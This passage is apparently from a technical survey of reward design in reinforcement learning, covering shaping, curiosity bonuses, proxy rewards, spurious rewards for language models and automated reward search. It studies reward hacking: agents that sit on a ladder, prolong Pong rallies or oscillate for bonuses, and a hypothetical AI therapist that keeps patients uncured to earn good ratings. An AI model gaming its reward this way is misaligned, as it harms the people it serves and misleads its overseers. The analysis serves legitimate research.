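| Learner and reward | Average attempts to open 10 presses | Average attempts to open 30 presses |
|---|---|---|
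| Q-learning from zeros, success-only reward | 1,024 | 1.07 billion |
| Q-learning from zeros, shaped reward | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Remembers rewarded presses only, shaped reward | 11 | 31 |
| Sees only the total of each attempt, either reward | 1,024 | 1.07 billion |

The last row describes a learner that starts with random presses and adjusts its policy after each attempt based on that attempt's total reward. Shaping leaves the totals at 1 for opening the lock and 0 for failing, so both rewards give this learner the same information. With thirty presses, shaping cuts Q-learning's training time by a factor of about 65 million but does not speed up this learner.

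Many policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, fall in between. They make each action more or less likely according to the rewards that came after it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping does not change the average update of such an algorithm and can make individual updates noisier. When an attempt on a four-press lock fails after three correct presses, the success-only reward gives all four presses a weight of 0. The shaped reward gives them weights of 0, −1/4, −1/2 and −3/4, so the algorithm makes the correct second and third presses less likely. In other failed attempts, wrong presses at the same positions get the same negative weights, and over many attempts these changes cancel out.

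An algorithm of this family that also learns the value of each state can do better, because it can credit a press with the reward plus the change in value. The first correct press on the shaped lock then already gets positive credit. By the same substitution as before, this is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ.

### Where shaping falls short of other rewards

If shaping can help a learner this much without changing the best policies, a designer might search for a good reward only among potentials. Sorg tested this restriction on agents that plan by imagining a number of steps ahead. Such agents often add an estimate of how good the last imagined state is, to account for the rewards after it. Sorg proved that this has the same effect as potential-based shaping with the estimate as the potential, because the potentials of the states in between cancel.

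A potential can therefore change the score of an imagined route only through its two ends. If two routes go from s₁ to s₃ in the same number of steps, one through s₂ and the other through s₄, no potential can favour one over the other, but an unrestricted reward can. The restriction on potentials does no harm if the agent considers every possible outcome with its correct probability, since the right potential then makes up exactly for the steps beyond the planning limit. Planners that estimate outcomes from a few samples make errors at every step, and adjusting the score at the end does not correct them.

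Sorg's test was a marble maze, a five-by-five grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earned 1, falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start, and one move in five slipped sideways. The planner sampled only two outcomes for each action it considered. A gradient method tuned either a potential, with one number per cell, or an unrestricted reward, with one number for each combination of cell, action and next cell. The unrestricted reward did better at every planning depth.

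He then removed the slipping and ran UCT, a planner that uses the results of earlier simulated runs to choose which routes to examine, with 100 runs per decision. Unrestricted rewards brought the agent close to the best possible behaviour at all depths he tested. Tuned potentials helped less when the agent planned 15 steps ahead than when it planned 5. At 5 steps, a tuned potential beat one set to the exact value of each state, so the best potential depends on the planner.

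The unrestricted rewards in the maze had many more numbers to tune, which might account for their advantage. For the board game Othello, Sorg gave both kinds of reward the same 64 features, one per square, and reports that the unrestricted kind still did better. But shaping does just as well for a planner that is limited only in how far ahead it looks.

### Tuning a heuristic bonus

An unrestricted reward brings back the danger of the circling bicycle, so a designer needs some way to catch bonuses that lead the agent astray. Gupta and colleagues automate this. The designer provides a primary reward for the task itself and a heuristic bonus that may or may not help. Their method, BARFI, trains the policy on

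r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · primary reward + φ₃(s) · bonus

and adjusts the φ terms so that the trained policy scores higher on the primary reward. It is a version of the optimal reward problem that starts from the designer's guess.

BARFI avoids retraining the policy from scratch each time it adjusts the reward. A policy stops changing when its average update reaches zero, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change in the reward moves that stopping point. The method also tunes the discount used in training and penalises high discounts. A policy trained with a low discount can do well on the task only if the reward shows quickly whether an action was good, so the penalty favours rewards that do this.

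Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with simply adding the bonus and with using the bonus as if it were a potential. In CartPole, the program balances a pole on a cart and can score up to 500. In MountainCar, it has to rock a car back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the best scores are close to 1.

| How the bonus entered the reward | CartPole, bonus for good actions | CartPole, bonus for bad actions | MountainCar, bonus for good actions | MountainCar, bonus for speed |
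|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The CartPole bonus in the middle row depended on the action as well as the state, which the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not allow. The difference γb(s′, a′) − b(s, a), where b is the bonus, adds up over the rest of an episode to −b(s, a), apart from a term for the last step. A policy-gradient learner therefore gets less reward for an action that earns the bonus, so a bonus for good actions discourages them and a bonus for bad actions helps the learner avoid them. The row's poor scores are little evidence against ordinary potentials, which depend only on the state.

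In a grid world, agents received a bonus of 50 for entering the centre and a primary reward of 100 at the goal, which encouraged them to keep returning to the centre. BARFI learned to penalise the centre. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, all the methods learned when the penalty for effort was small, but only BARFI and a variant made progress when it was four times as large.

BARFI still scores each policy by the primary reward. If that is the success-only reward for a twenty-press lock and the policy never opens it, the score stays at 0 and doesn't show how to improve the bonus. BARFI first trains on the simple sum of the two rewards during a warm-up period, so its first successes have to come from that sum or from chance.

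### Paying for means as if they were ends

A designer can also reward progress by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant learns a reward for eating vegetables, it may treat them as an end rather than a means to health, and never look for a healthier ice cream.

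Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to reject the defence that this merely shapes the reward and helps the agent to work as a person would. The common state gives 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds only with a small probability ε. A successful attempt leads to an intermediate state that gives −1 per step, where the agent can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M, and then the agent returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

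With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19. Now suppose that a proxy reward gives 1 for the intermediate state, instead of −1, and is otherwise correct. The averages per step for four policies are:

| Policy | Designer's objective | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random everywhere | 0.089 | 0.108 |
| Always tries to leave the common state, then chooses at random | 0.175 | 0.214 |
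| Always moves on | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Goes to the intermediate state and stays | −1 | 1 |

The best policy for the proxy is the worst one for the designer, yet the EPIC distance between the two rewards is small. It is about 0.04 if the coverage distribution weights each next state equally. In the maze experiment of Gleave and colleagues, a regression reward with a similar distance, 0.036, trained good policies.

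Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for proxies that mix the true reward r with the value V* of each state under the best policy:

(1 − β) r + βV*

For any fixed share β above zero, the best policy for the mixture stays in the intermediate state once M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a share of about 6% is enough. Shaping with V* as the potential doesn't have this effect, because it rewards changes in value. The agent would get a bonus of about 18.6 for entering the intermediate state, but each further step there would still carry a penalty of 1.

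A common way of learning rewards from people can produce the harmful mixture. The algorithm assumes that people compare two short pieces of behaviour by the rewards within them. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, their expectations end up in the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues show that when such people compare single steps from the same state, and enough data links all the states, the algorithm learns V* itself, up to a constant. With longer pieces, it learns a mixture.

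Marklund and colleagues' evidence from trained systems comes mainly from *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018). In that paper, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there, because the learned reward was high on the ladder. It could stay there indefinitely but could finish the level only once. In the three-state example, too, the means is easy to repeat and the end is not. The theorem covers only that example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value.

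The trained-policy standard correctly gives the proxy the lowest possible score, but a test that stops too early can miss the problem. A learner might first discover that leaving the common state earns more reward, and only later that staying in the intermediate state earns even more. Its score on the designer's objective would then rise from 0.089 to 0.175 before falling to −1, and a researcher who ended the run at 0.175 would approve the proxy.

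The test can also fail if its score contains the same mistake as the reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns its reward from people's choices between therapy transcripts. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute earns a high reward because it is a step towards a cure, while a cured patient brings no further reward. The best policy under this reward may be to ask for one minute in every session and never for longer. A provider would notice the problem if it counted recovered patients, but it could see good ratings for years if it had people rate each transcript separately.

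## Curiosity, novelty and random rewards that carry no task information

A shaped reward contains someone's idea of how to do the task, even if it is a bad idea, like the bonus that made the bicycle ride in circles. Other rewards, which researchers call intrinsic, contain no such idea. The program computes them from its own experience, such as how unfamiliar a screen is, and the same formula can be used for any game or robot. The bonus for opening empty boxes in Singh and colleagues' experiments was more specific, because a search had selected it for one kind of world.

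An intrinsic reward does poorly by the fidelity standard, since nothing ensures that it ranks policies as the designer would. Reward distances such as EPIC do not apply directly to a novelty bonus, because they compare fixed functions of a transition, and the bonus for a given transition shrinks each time the agent makes it.

The simplest kind pays for rarity. The agent in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, which found 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, received an extra

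β / √(N(s) + 0.01)

for each state s, where N(s) estimates how often the agent has seen s. The bonus is about β after one visit, β/10 after a hundred and β/100 after ten thousand. Hardly any two screens of a video game are identical, so the method estimates N from a model that assigns a probability to every screen. If seeing a screen once more raises its probability by 1%, the estimate is about 100.

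### Rewarding prediction errors

Another kind of bonus pays the agent for what it fails to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, began from a difficulty with this idea. An agent watching leaves in a breeze will never predict every pixel, so a reward for errors in predicted pixels would keep it staring at the tree. They wanted the prediction to cover only things that the agent controls or that can affect it. After each action, their program computes the reward as follows:

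1. An encoder network turns the screens before and after the action into two lists of numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. The encoder trains together with this model, so it has no incentive to record leaves, which don't help the guess.
3. A forward model predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action.
4. The reward is (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale.

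All the networks keep training on the agent's experience, so familiar transitions earn less and less.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms from the game Doom, where the only task reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the A3C algorithm never learned to reach it, while A3C with the curiosity reward always did. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, probably two of three, since the researchers ran each setting three times. The curious agent also reached the vest in every run from 270 steps when white noise covered 40% of its view, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled.

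They also ran a control that replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers from several distributions. None of those agents reached the vest. Without this control, a reader could suspect that any fluctuating reward would have gotten the agent out of its starting room.

In Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only for curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies on the way. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The policy from the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level, but after further training there on curiosity alone, it covered only 97.5. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a hard spot, so everything before it became familiar, the reward fell close to zero, and the policy slowly decayed.

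### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

They also hid the end of each episode from the learner, so losing the last life was an ordinary transition back to the opening screen. They did this because the end-of-episode signal can carry task information. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score, since the player stays alive by hitting the ball, which breaks bricks.

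Curious agents with an encoder from an inverse model outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and those with a fixed, untrained encoder did so in 70%. An appendix gives figures of 71% and 67% for most of the training process. Beating a random player is a weak test, but in some games the curious agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play.

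Burda and colleagues attribute the successes to how people design games. Designers lay out levels so that progress brings new things, and the points lie along the same route. Dying sends the agent back to the start, which it has seen many times and can predict, so an agent rewarded for surprise learns to avoid dying. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the agent hits more of them, and the familiar full wall returns when the lives run out. With 2,048 copies of Mario running in parallel, the curiosity-driven agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

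In Pong, the agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces rather than points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours. This reward would satisfy an observer who only wanted long rallies, but not a designer who wanted to win.

A novelty bonus helps with a task only if the environment makes progress look new. With the lock, a wrong press returns the program to the familiar start, while a correct press takes it to a stage it has seen less often, so the bonus encourages it to open the lock. On the sealed lock, right and wrong presses look equally new, so the bonus doesn't help.

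### Skills that tell themselves apart

A single curious policy is a gamble on whether the agent's curiosity happens to coincide with the task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained many policies at once, which they call skills, and rewarded them for being distinguishable. At the start of each episode the program draws a skill z at random and follows it to the end. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state s and estimates the probability q(z | s) that skill z is the one running. The reward is

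log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With six equally likely skills, a state in which the discriminator is certain and right earns 1.79, a state that tells it nothing earns 0, and a state in which it gives the true skill only a 1% chance earns −2.81. The policies therefore spread out into different parts of the environment. The learning algorithm also favours random actions, which pushes the skills further apart.

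HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many curves but never in a straight line. On two classic tasks, balancing a pendulum and getting a car out of a valley, some skills solved the task, each in a different way.

These skills are good policies trained with a reward that ignores the task, but the task reward is still needed to choose among them. Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill with the highest task reward and trained it further on that reward, which was faster than starting from a random network. They did not count the steps spent learning the skills, assuming that this experience is freely available or can be spread over many later tasks. On a navigation task with the ant, they improved performance by giving the discriminator only the position of the ant's centre of mass,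 which is a hint that position matters.

The term −log p(z) also adds some information about the task. It keeps the reward nonnegative as long as the discriminator does better than chance, which encourages the agent to stay alive, much like the survival bonus in Breakout. Eysenbach and colleagues note that one can drop the term for tasks such as the car in the valley, where finishing quickly is better. Dropping it for that reason requires the designer to know something about the task.

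### The noisy television

Prediction errors can come from randomness as well as unfamiliarity. Even a perfect model cannot reliably predict a random outcome, so a reward for prediction error never fades. In the standard thought experiment, a curious agent stays forever in front of a television showing static.

A third button could be added to the four-press lock that switches a light on or off at random without ending the attempt. The best forecast of the light is 0.5, so the curiosity reward, which is the squared forecast error, is 0.25 on every press. At γ = 0.99, pressing this button forever is worth 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25, while opening the lock is worth less than 1. Multiplying the curiosity reward by 0.01 reduces the value of pressing the button to 0.25 and makes opening the lock the best policy again, but it also makes the reward that leads the program to the later presses a hundred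 times smaller.

Pathak's encoder ignores noise that the agent cannot influence. It protects less well against noise that the agent's own actions cause, because a change on the screen then helps the inverse model guess the action. Burda and colleagues tested this case by putting a television in one of their mazes and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

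Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed this source of error by changing what the network has to predict. They start with a target network, whose random weights never change, and train a predictor network to reproduce its output on the screens the agent sees. The reward for a screen x is the squared difference between the two outputs:

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

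Here f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The error is large on screens unlike those in the training data and small on familiar ones. The target network is fixed and always gives the same output for a given screen, so randomness in what happens next doesn't add to the error. With the light on the lock, the predictor has only two pictures to learn, and the bonus soon disappears.

Agents trained on this reward alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. They could reach new rooms only by picking up keys and opening doors, which also scores points. Burda and colleagues then added the game's score to the reward and compared the result with plain PPO and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. Each figure is the mean final score.

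| Game | Random network distillation | Next-screen prediction bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the next-screen bonus made the agent far worse than no bonus. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not tell whether its next step would take it into the other room. The agent ended up oscillating between two rooms, collecting the bonus from its prediction errors. The fixed target prevented this, but the agent still developed habits that the score doesn't reward. Once it had collected all the points it could get reliably, it jumped back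 and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states remain rare in its experience because they are dangerous.

The bonus also failed to lead the agent through long plans. To finish the level, a player has to save two of the four keys for the last two doors, giving up the points for opening easier doors earlier, and the agent rarely found this strategy. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the random network needs a suitable initialisation and that the bonus disappears over time as the predictor learns to generalise. The disappearing bonus is a problem for an agent that still has rooms to find, but it is an advantage under the fidelity standard, since only the task reward remains once the bonus reaches zero.

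### Testing the bonuses on one learner

Comparisons between published exploration bonuses often change the learner as well as the reward. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) held the learner fixed in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. Every agent used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained for 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then ran it on other games. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, DQN's usual method, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action.

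On Montezuma's Revenge the baseline did poorly and the bonuses helped, with an old count-based method matching the newer ones at about 5,000 points. On the other five hard games there was no visible difference between the bonuses and the baseline, and on Gravitar the baseline beat the other methods by a wide margin. One of the five was Venture, where plain PPO had scored 0 in the experiment of Burda and colleagues, so a bonus that one learner seems to need can be unnecessary for another.

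On easier Atari games, where random actions score plenty of points, the count-based agents did worse than the baseline on every game except Seaquest. Random network distillation and Pathak's curiosity only matched the baseline. The most consistent method, NoisyNets, adds noise to the weights of the agent's network, so that the agent explores while training only on the game's own score.

Taïga and colleagues used only the basic bonus from random network distillation, without other parts of the method that its inventors had found critical. They also trained for about a tenth as many frames as the original experiments, which used 1.97 billion. Their results therefore don't rule out that the full method does better with more experience. In a later version, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), they suggest that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may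 come more from changes in the agents' architecture than from better exploration. The columns in the table above share an algorithm, which avoids part of this problem, and the large gains appear on three of the six games.

### Paying the bonus back

Potential-based shaping offers a way to add a curiosity bonus without changing which policies are best, but the theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes that the potential depends only on the state. A curiosity bonus depends on the agent's entire past, through the networks that compute it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on more than the state and gives a method for converting intrinsic rewards into this form.

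As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the method, the agent collects its bonuses as usual, and the method subtracts their total at the last step of the episode. With γ = 1, an agent that earned bonuses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has 1.0 subtracted from its final reward. With a discount, the method subtracts more for a bonus the earlier the agent received it, so that the discounted total is still zero. The potential is the sum of the bonuses so far, and it is reset to zero at the end of the episode, the same condition Grześ needed for ordinary potentials.

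On the lock with the light, the agent now gains 25 from 100 presses of the third button and then loses 25, so pressing it has no lasting value and opening the lock is again the best policy. Forbes and colleagues report that in two small test environments, one where the agent has to find a key to open a door and one where it walks along a cliff, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a poor policy and could speed up training.

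A longer paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), limits the guarantee to an agent that "has converged to an optimal policy". An agent that is still learning may spend a long time at the light before it connects the bonuses with the repayment. The repayment is also subtracted from the reward for whichever action comes last. If the program presses the light 100 times and then opens the lock, opening the lock earns 1 − 25 = −24, and a learner that credits each action mainly with its immediate reward could learn to avoid it. The method also needs episodes that end. Burda and colleagues found that their agents explored more rooms when the curiosity return continued past "game over", because an agent whose future bonuses stop at its death becomes too cautious. The form that satisfies the fidelity standard therefore lacks a feature that helped exploration.

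### Random rewards for language models

In Pathak's maze, random numbers were useless as a reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, obtained a very different result with language models. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training that produced R1-Zero, in which a program normally checks each answer. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, and the test was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. They then replaced the check with other rewards, including one assigned at random. Shao and colleagues give these gains in accuracy:

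| Reward used in training | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Correct answer, on a single training example | 26.0 |
| Incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format of the answer only | 13.8 |

Some of these rewards do carry information, because a model's most frequent answer is right more often than chance and the single example has a correct answer. The random reward carries none, yet it achieved almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Checking correctness added 7.7 points over the random reward on this test. Without the random reward as a control, the researchers might have credited the correctness check with all 29.1 points.

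A random reward should not push the model in any direction on average. In GRPO, if half the answers in a group receive 1 and half receive 0, those with 1 get a weight of +1 and those with 0 get −1. The rewards don't depend on the answers, so each answer is equally likely to get either weight, and the updates cancel out over many groups.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update from changing the probability of a token (a word or a piece of one) too much. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. If the model already chooses a token with probability 0.9, a 20% increase would take the probability above 1, so the limit never stops an upward push. It does stop a downward push at 0.72. For a token with probability 0.05, the limit stops pushes in both directions, at 0.06 and 0.04. Random pushes therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does most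 of the time. This is a simplified picture, but it shows how an update rule can favor some outputs even when the reward doesn't.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is writing a solution as code without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often produced no gains in Llama3 and OLMo2 models, which suggests that the benefit depends on what a model learned in pretraining.

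### Memory, strength or clipping

Later work disputes this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of training with imperfect checkers, describes the competing explanations. One is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. A model that can recite a problem may well have seen its answer too, and almost any training could make that answer easier to retrieve. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025.

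Another account is that strong models gain from random rewards whatever their family. According to the survey, the evidence is that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random-reward training with clipping mainly changes the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads its choices. The paper also argues that its training data isn't contaminated, because none of its datasets appear among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. This covers the questions used for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the model never saw the test problems, which is the issue the completion experiment addresses.

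*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping could strengthen both a habit of reciting memorised solutions and a habit of writing code.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already nearly do. It trains versions of OLMo-2, one of the model families in which Shao and colleagues often saw no gain. When two versions trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other, so the difference came from their starting points. The paper also replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens, and training then went differently depending on whether the instruction to solve a maths problem still came before them. According to the paper, the prompt can elicit useful behaviour that the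 model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

This also explains why the same kind of reward failed in Pathak's maze. That agent began with no skill at walking through rooms, so random updates had nothing to strengthen, whereas a language model already has most of the skill its task requires before training with the reward begins.

The score before training should also be checked. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies reported in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised evaluations of the same models. They argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model given a good prompt, such as one with a few worked examples, since prompting requires no training. If a poor prompt lowers the score before training, part of the later gain may come only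 from the model learning to answer in the expected way, which almost any reward could bring about.

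## Choosing a reward by training on it

By training agents and comparing game scores, researchers learned that a novelty bonus helps on Montezuma's Revenge and makes no difference on Gravitar, which they couldn't have told from its formula. Reward search turns such trials into a procedure in which an outer loop proposes reward functions, an inner loop trains a policy on each, and a separate score ranks the policies. The learner need not receive the score. The procedure is a practical attempt at the optimal reward problem, and its versions differ mainly in how they pick the next reward to try.

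### Trying whole rewards

Singh and colleagues tried every reward on a list, which was practical because each reward had only a few numbers to set. With nine possible values for each number, four numbers give 6,561 combinations and eight give about 43 million.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with genetic programming. The candidates are small programs that compute a reward from the agent's state. Each program is used to train agents, and the programs whose agents achieve the highest fitness are used to produce the next generation. Niekum tested this on the grid with food and water in the corners. When the evolved programs received only hunger and thirst, they beat the best reward from the exhaustive search because they weren't limited to the numbers on the list. Adding the agent's position gave a slightly better reward,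 but evolution took about ten generations to catch up with the version without it. Adding up to four variables that contained random numbers slowed the search only a little. Niekum doesn't say how many agents he trained.

Robotics researchers later searched on a larger scale. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a simulated robot to drive through an office building. For the task of reaching a given point, the score was the probability of arriving. The reward was a weighted sum of six terms: a constant for each time step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and arrival. An optimiser chose the first weights at random and later ones based on the finished trials. A second phase kept the best reward and searched over the sizes of the neural networks. Each task took 1,000 trials of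 5 million steps, and the researchers gave the time required as 12 days.

The resulting weights don't look like anybody's preferences. The reward function gives 16.1 for arrival and subtracts 0.446 for each time step and 0.120 for a collision. The robot acts five times a second, so a collision lowers the reward by about as much as a twentieth of a second's delay. Another term adds 0.671 per step for every metre between the robot and the nearest obstacle, which may do more to prevent crashes than the collision penalty does.

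The robot scored 0.90 at reaching the goal, against 0.54 with a hand-tuned reward. On a second task, following a path, the scores were 0.56 and 0.26. The gains were much smaller in three buildings that the robots had not trained in. There the searched policy for reaching a point succeeded 89% of the time and the hand-tuned one 86.5%, while on path following the rates were 98.7% and 88.3%. Robots with the hand-tuned policy also tended to twirl, alternating between forward and reverse, which made their paths longer. The search changed the networks as well as the reward, so none of these gains can be attributed to the reward alone.

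### Following a gradient

All these searches treat training as a black box that takes in a reward and puts out a score. If researchers know how the learner works, they can use calculus to find which small change in the reward would raise the score.

Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, did this for a learner much like Q-learning. The reward at one step changes the table of values, the table changes later actions, and those actions change the fitness. Their method runs an agent for one life, then works backwards from the last step, adding up each reward's effect on the final fitness. In the food-and-water grid, it took a little over 100 lives and minutes of computing to turn a random reward into one nearly as good as the best found by exhaustive search. However, a simple hand-written reward of 1 for a meal and −0.1 for everything else did slightly better and needed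 no search.

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis avoided starting a new life for each reward. Their method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), adjusts the reward while the agent lives. The agent plans d steps ahead using its current reward, whose adjustable numbers form a list θ, and chooses action a with probability μ(a), which is higher for actions that score better in the plan. After each action, two updates follow:

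z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

θ ← θ + α(r·z − λθ)

Here r is the designer's reward, ∇μ(a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the last action more likely, and z is a running sum of these directions in which older actions count less. When the agent eats a worm, r is 1, and θ moves so that the actions that led to the worm become more likely. The term λθ stops θ from growing without limit. The program gets ∇μ(a) by differentiating through the plan, which it can do while planning. Sorg and colleagues prove that θ settles at a stable point, typically a local optimum of the designer's objective.

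They tested PGRD in a small version of their corridor world, where the worm is never more than six steps away. As in their earlier tests, a changed reward helped only agents that could not plan all the way to the worm. At every planning depth below six, agents that adjusted their reward did better over 5,000 steps than agents that planned equally far with the designer's reward. They then gave the agents a map without the walls between corridors. With one adjustable number for every combination of situation and action, the agents still reached the best possible behaviour, but took more than ten times as long.

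A reward this flexible can make up for any error in the map. For any table of scores C(o, a) for taking action a in situation o, setting

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max C(o′, a′)

makes unlimited planning return exactly C, whatever the model T predicts. The sum runs over the next situations o′. At that point the reward is a way of writing down a policy, and comparing it with the designer's preferences tells the designer little.

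PGRD needs only one life per agent, but Sorg and colleagues also searched over its learning settings, α and β, for each planning depth. The extra lives used in that search count toward the experience the method requires.

An agent that plans has a fixed rule for turning rewards into actions. Zheng, Oh and Singh, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), extended the idea to agents whose policy is itself a network in training. One network with weights θ is the policy. A second network with weights η produces an extra reward for each action, which the program scales and adds to the task reward. Each round has two steps:

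θ′ = θ + α ∇J_total(θ)

η′ = η + β ∇J_task(θ′) · (∂θ′/∂η)

The first step improves the policy on the sum of the two rewards. The second step adjusts the extra reward, using only the task reward as its measure. It estimates how a slightly different extra reward would have changed the new policy, and whether that change would have earned more on the task. For example, if a larger bonus for jumping would have made jumping more likely, and jumping led to points, this step raises the bonus.

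On 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps each, agents trained with a learned extra reward beat the same agents without it on every game, and by more than 10% on nine. Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on five simulated-robot tasks where the task reward arrived only every 20 steps, with ten runs each. The learned reward helped on four and hurt on Ant, a four-legged walker. In one variant, the policy trained on the learned reward alone. It did about as well as a policy trained on both rewards on three tasks, better on HalfCheetah and worse on Hopper.

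Like BARFI, these gradient methods can't improve a reward until the agent has some success, because a task reward that is always 0 gives them no direction. Dabney and Barto had this problem in hard versions of the grid, and they changed the reward at random when a life ended without a meal. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a later method in which the agent learns its own reward and also gets bonuses for exploring, which can lead it to a first success.

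### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can propose a reward that makes sense before any training has succeeded. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 as the outer loop for 29 simulated-robot tasks:

1. GPT-4 receives the program code of the simulated world, without its reward, and a short description of the task. It writes 16 reward functions as code.
2. The system trains policies on these rewards and scores them with the task's own measure. For 20 tasks that need two robot hands, the measure is simply success or failure.
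3. A program lists how the score and each component of the best reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads this list together with the best reward and writes 16 new versions.

Each search has five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per task. They compared the final rewards with ones written by hand by the tasks' designers, who were reinforcement learning researchers. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine tasks of the first group and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. Ma and colleagues say Eureka outperforms experts on 83% of tasks, so their figure seems to include ties. The average improvement was 52% on a scale that compares the human reward with training directly on the score. The comparison disadvantaged Eureka in one way, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned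 for the human rewards.

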